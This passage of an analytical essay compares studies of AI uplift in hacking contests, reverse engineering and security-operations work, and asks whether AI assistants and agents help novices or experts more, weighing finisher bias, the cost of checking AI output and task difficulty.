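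Missing knowledge can't explain why the top teams in the Hack The Box contest had the largest speed advantage, though it is consistent with the contest's solve rates, where AI-assisted teams had the smallest advantage among the top teams.

### Checking takes up more of an expert's savings

EURECOM describes checking the AI's work as a "tax" that often cancels out experts' gains. Even if everyone checked equally carefully, checking would use up a larger share of the time experts save, because they need less time without AI. Suppose the AI produces an answer in 5 minutes and checking it takes 10. A novice who would have needed 60 minutes alone is four times as fast with AI, while an expert who would have needed 20 is only 1.33 times as fast. A novice who skips the check is 12 times as fast, but may have the wrong answer.

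If this explains the disagreement, experts should gain more where checking is quick. The contest and the reverse engineering study fit this. A CTF accepts or rejects a flag immediately, whereas people reading the compiled programs could not run them to test an idea. Meta's trial is harder to explain, because its experts could try the model's suggestions at once and still gained almost nothing. One of them told Wan and colleagues that the model often reduced efficiency by "trying to be more helpful than it needed to be", and long answers take time to read even when nobody checks them.

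Evidence that experts check the AI's suggestions more than novices do is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that trust in the AI fell after the contest, especially among participants who knew more about hacking. But during the contest, even people with high expertise in both hacking and AI usually ran suggested commands straight away.

The evidence on false leads is also unclear. EURECOM writes that experts were among those most affected by the model's invented flaws, but *Decompiling the Synergy* doesn't state how many of the three people who reported such flaws were experts. AI also gave both groups more to read, as the average number of names, comments and other labels on a program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices.

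### Agents reward people who can direct them

With a chatbot, the user still has to carry out every step. An agent can carry out many steps alone, so a person who can tell promising leads from hopeless ones may be able to direct several agents at once. If so, experts should gain most from agents and novices from chatbots.

The table matches this prediction, since the only study with agents is also the only one in which the top group gained most. The 12.5% slowdown that Hack The Box reported among weaker AI-assisted teams fits too. But the match is weak evidence, because the contest differed from the other studies in several other ways, including how it defined skill and when it started the clock.

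People use the same agent very differently. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, testers used between 44 million and 1.5 billion tokens in eight hours and intervened between 8 and 182 times. Those who used more tokens tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.54), but the paper doesn't report whether they were also more experienced.

Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams offers some further support, because agent accounts were much more common among the best teams. But Hack The Box counts only 46 of the 93 agent accounts as active, so some teams with an account may have hardly used it.

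Directing AI may also be a separate skill from hacking. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the error rate was 42% when the person had little experience of using AI for security and 17% when they had the most. People with little AI experience also received 91% of the refusals, in one case after asking directly for a target's social security number.

In the reverse engineering study, by contrast, people who had used AI more for this work made fewer requests (20 on average, compared with 35 for the others), but their understanding rates were not significantly different. This is probably because the researchers had already written the prompts behind the buttons. Only 75 of the 1,517 requests went through the chat window, so participants had little chance to benefit from prompting skill.

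Good guidance may matter less as agents improve. In the rerun by Sperisen and colleagues, the agent solved all of RAND's challenges with hardly any guidance. An expert can't save much time by guiding an agent that would succeed anyway. Guidance should matter more in long, open-ended tests, where the agent has to choose among many possible targets.

### Timing finishers and ranking by results

RAND and Hack The Box timed only people who succeeded, and Hack The Box also sorted teams by how well they did in the contest. If these choices caused the disagreement, studies that avoided them should disagree less.

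Meta and Basque and colleagues both defined skill before the task and largely avoided finisher bias. Both studies measured a larger gain for novices, although Meta's difference could be due to chance or practice. There is some evidence that the skill labels in Basque and colleagues' reverse engineering study reflected ability, since experts scored 4.79 points out of 8 without AI and novices scored 3.12.

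Only one contest provides evidence that experts gain more speed, and its ranking could have produced that pattern even if skill had no effect on the gains. The contest is probably the biggest reason the studies disagree, since the other three all weakly suggest that novices gain more.

Finisher bias also can't explain the novices' gain in reverse engineering, because that study gave points for partial solutions. But when people stopped might explain it. Before the study, its advisers estimated that an expert could solve either program within one hour and a novice within two. Novices stopped after about 70 minutes on average, and many had understood less than half of what the graders were looking for. If AI helps most at the start, as the study suggests, novices might have gained less per minute had they continued for two hours.

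RAND's ratios are harder to correct, because finisher bias could have pushed them in either direction.

### Easy tasks and impossible ones

An expert who can finish a task in ten minutes has little time to save, and may lose most of it starting an agent and reading its answer. On a very hard task, novices fail with or without AI, so nobody can calculate a speed ratio for them. Researchers can only compare the two groups' speed gains on tasks between these extremes.

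The machines in Meta's trial were easy, which may be why experts saved less than two minutes per phase. No novice completed the final phase in either hour, so the trial has no novice completion times for it. In RAND's trial, almost everyone failed the harder chains, so its speed ratios mainly describe the easiest one. Neither trial can show how much time an expert would save on a difficult job.

Hack The Box's top teams solved many hard challenges, which take longer and so leave more time to save. This could explain some of their large speed advantage, but the company doesn't publish speed by difficulty.

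In Hack The Box's data, AI-assisted teams solved 2.4 times as many of the very easy challenges as human-only teams, 3.89 times as many of the medium ones and 2.97 times as many of the hard ones. The company's briefing for security executives, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, therefore recommends giving AI to mid-career staff first, on the grounds that they mostly do medium-difficulty work. But the company did not measure the career stage of the people who solved the challenges.

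The peak at medium difficulty may also depend on the use of ratios:

| Difficulty | AI-assisted teams | Human-only teams | Difference | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 23.5 points | 2.2 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 14.2 points | 3.4 |

The ratio is higher for easy challenges than for very easy ones, but the difference in percentage points is smaller. AI can therefore seem more useful on either group, depending on the measure used.

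Even with better agents, speedup will be hard to measure on tasks that novices can't finish without AI. Novices with a current agent could probably finish RAND's harder chains, but hardly any would finish them without AI, so there would still be no unaided time to compare with. Completion uplift is a more useful measure than speedup for such tasks.

### More completions for novices, more speed for experts

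The same tool can raise completion rates more for novices and speed up experts more. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts attempt a task with an eight-hour limit, and we know how each person would do with and without an agent.

Without the agent, 20 novices finish, taking 6 hours on average. With it, those 20 take 4 hours, and another 40 finish in 7 hours. Without the agent, 90 experts finish, taking 4 hours on average. With it, those 90 take 2 hours, and another 5 finish in 6 hours.

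| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finish without AI | 20% | 90% |
| Finish with AI | 60% | 95% |
| Completion uplift | 40 points | 5 points |
| Speed ratio for people who finish either way | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Speed ratio among all finishers | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Speed ratio with non-finishers counted at 8 hours | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Experts gain more speed on all three measures, perhaps because they notice sooner when the agent is pursuing a dead end. Completion rises eight times as much for novices, largely because most experts could already do the task. A researcher who timed only the finishers would conclude that AI didn't make novices any faster, even though it tripled the number who succeeded.

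Hack The Box's results roughly fit this pattern, so its solve rates and speed ratios don't contradict each other. RAND's results don't fit it, because novices were ahead on both measures in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. Separating completion from speed therefore doesn't explain why RAND and Hack The Box disagree about speed.

### Microsoft's trials on defensive work

Microsoft tested novices and experienced staff separately before any of these four studies came out. Its trials, published in March 2024, covered the defensive work of investigating possible attacks on a company's systems with help from Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams. The assistant summarises alerts, explains suspicious scripts and writes searches of security logs.

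*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) reports one overall result for this work, a 23% reduction in time (a speed ratio of 1.30). In another Microsoft trial, IT administrators took 30.69% less time (a ratio of 1.44) and were 34.53% more accurate.

These ratios are close to RAND's 1.4 for technical participants. But we can't tell from the overall figure whether novices gain more. If the two groups were weighted equally, an average saving of 23% could mean that novices saved 30% and experts 16%, or the reverse.

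Bono and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, also studied the assistant's effect in real security teams. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of about 95,000 incidents. Relative to the other organisations, adopters resolved incidents 3% more slowly in the first month, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third month on.

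Only the last result was statistically significant, and it was barely so. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 51%. Adopters previously needed 58 minutes per incident, so a 30% reduction would save them about 17 minutes.

Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn how to use the assistant. If so, a trial that gives people a new tool for an hour or a day may underestimate its eventual value, and whoever learns the tool faster may gain more at first. But the trend is weak evidence of such learning, because an organisation that buys the assistant may hire staff or buy other software around the same time. The records also don't separate novices from experts.

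### A 2026 experiment that graded skill beforehand

Yu and colleagues' experiment avoids several of these problems. They graded every tester from CVs, documented project experience and any available public profiles before assigning anyone to a group. The testers with AI used a current agent, and nobody could finish the task, so finisher bias could not distort the results.

The paper doesn't compare the gains at each grade. But testers with AI did better than their partners in nearly every pair, and made findings on more systems in 16 of the 20, so experienced testers probably benefited too.

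The experiment measured output in eight hours rather than speed, so it doesn't show whether the more experienced testers sped up by a larger factor than the less experienced ones.
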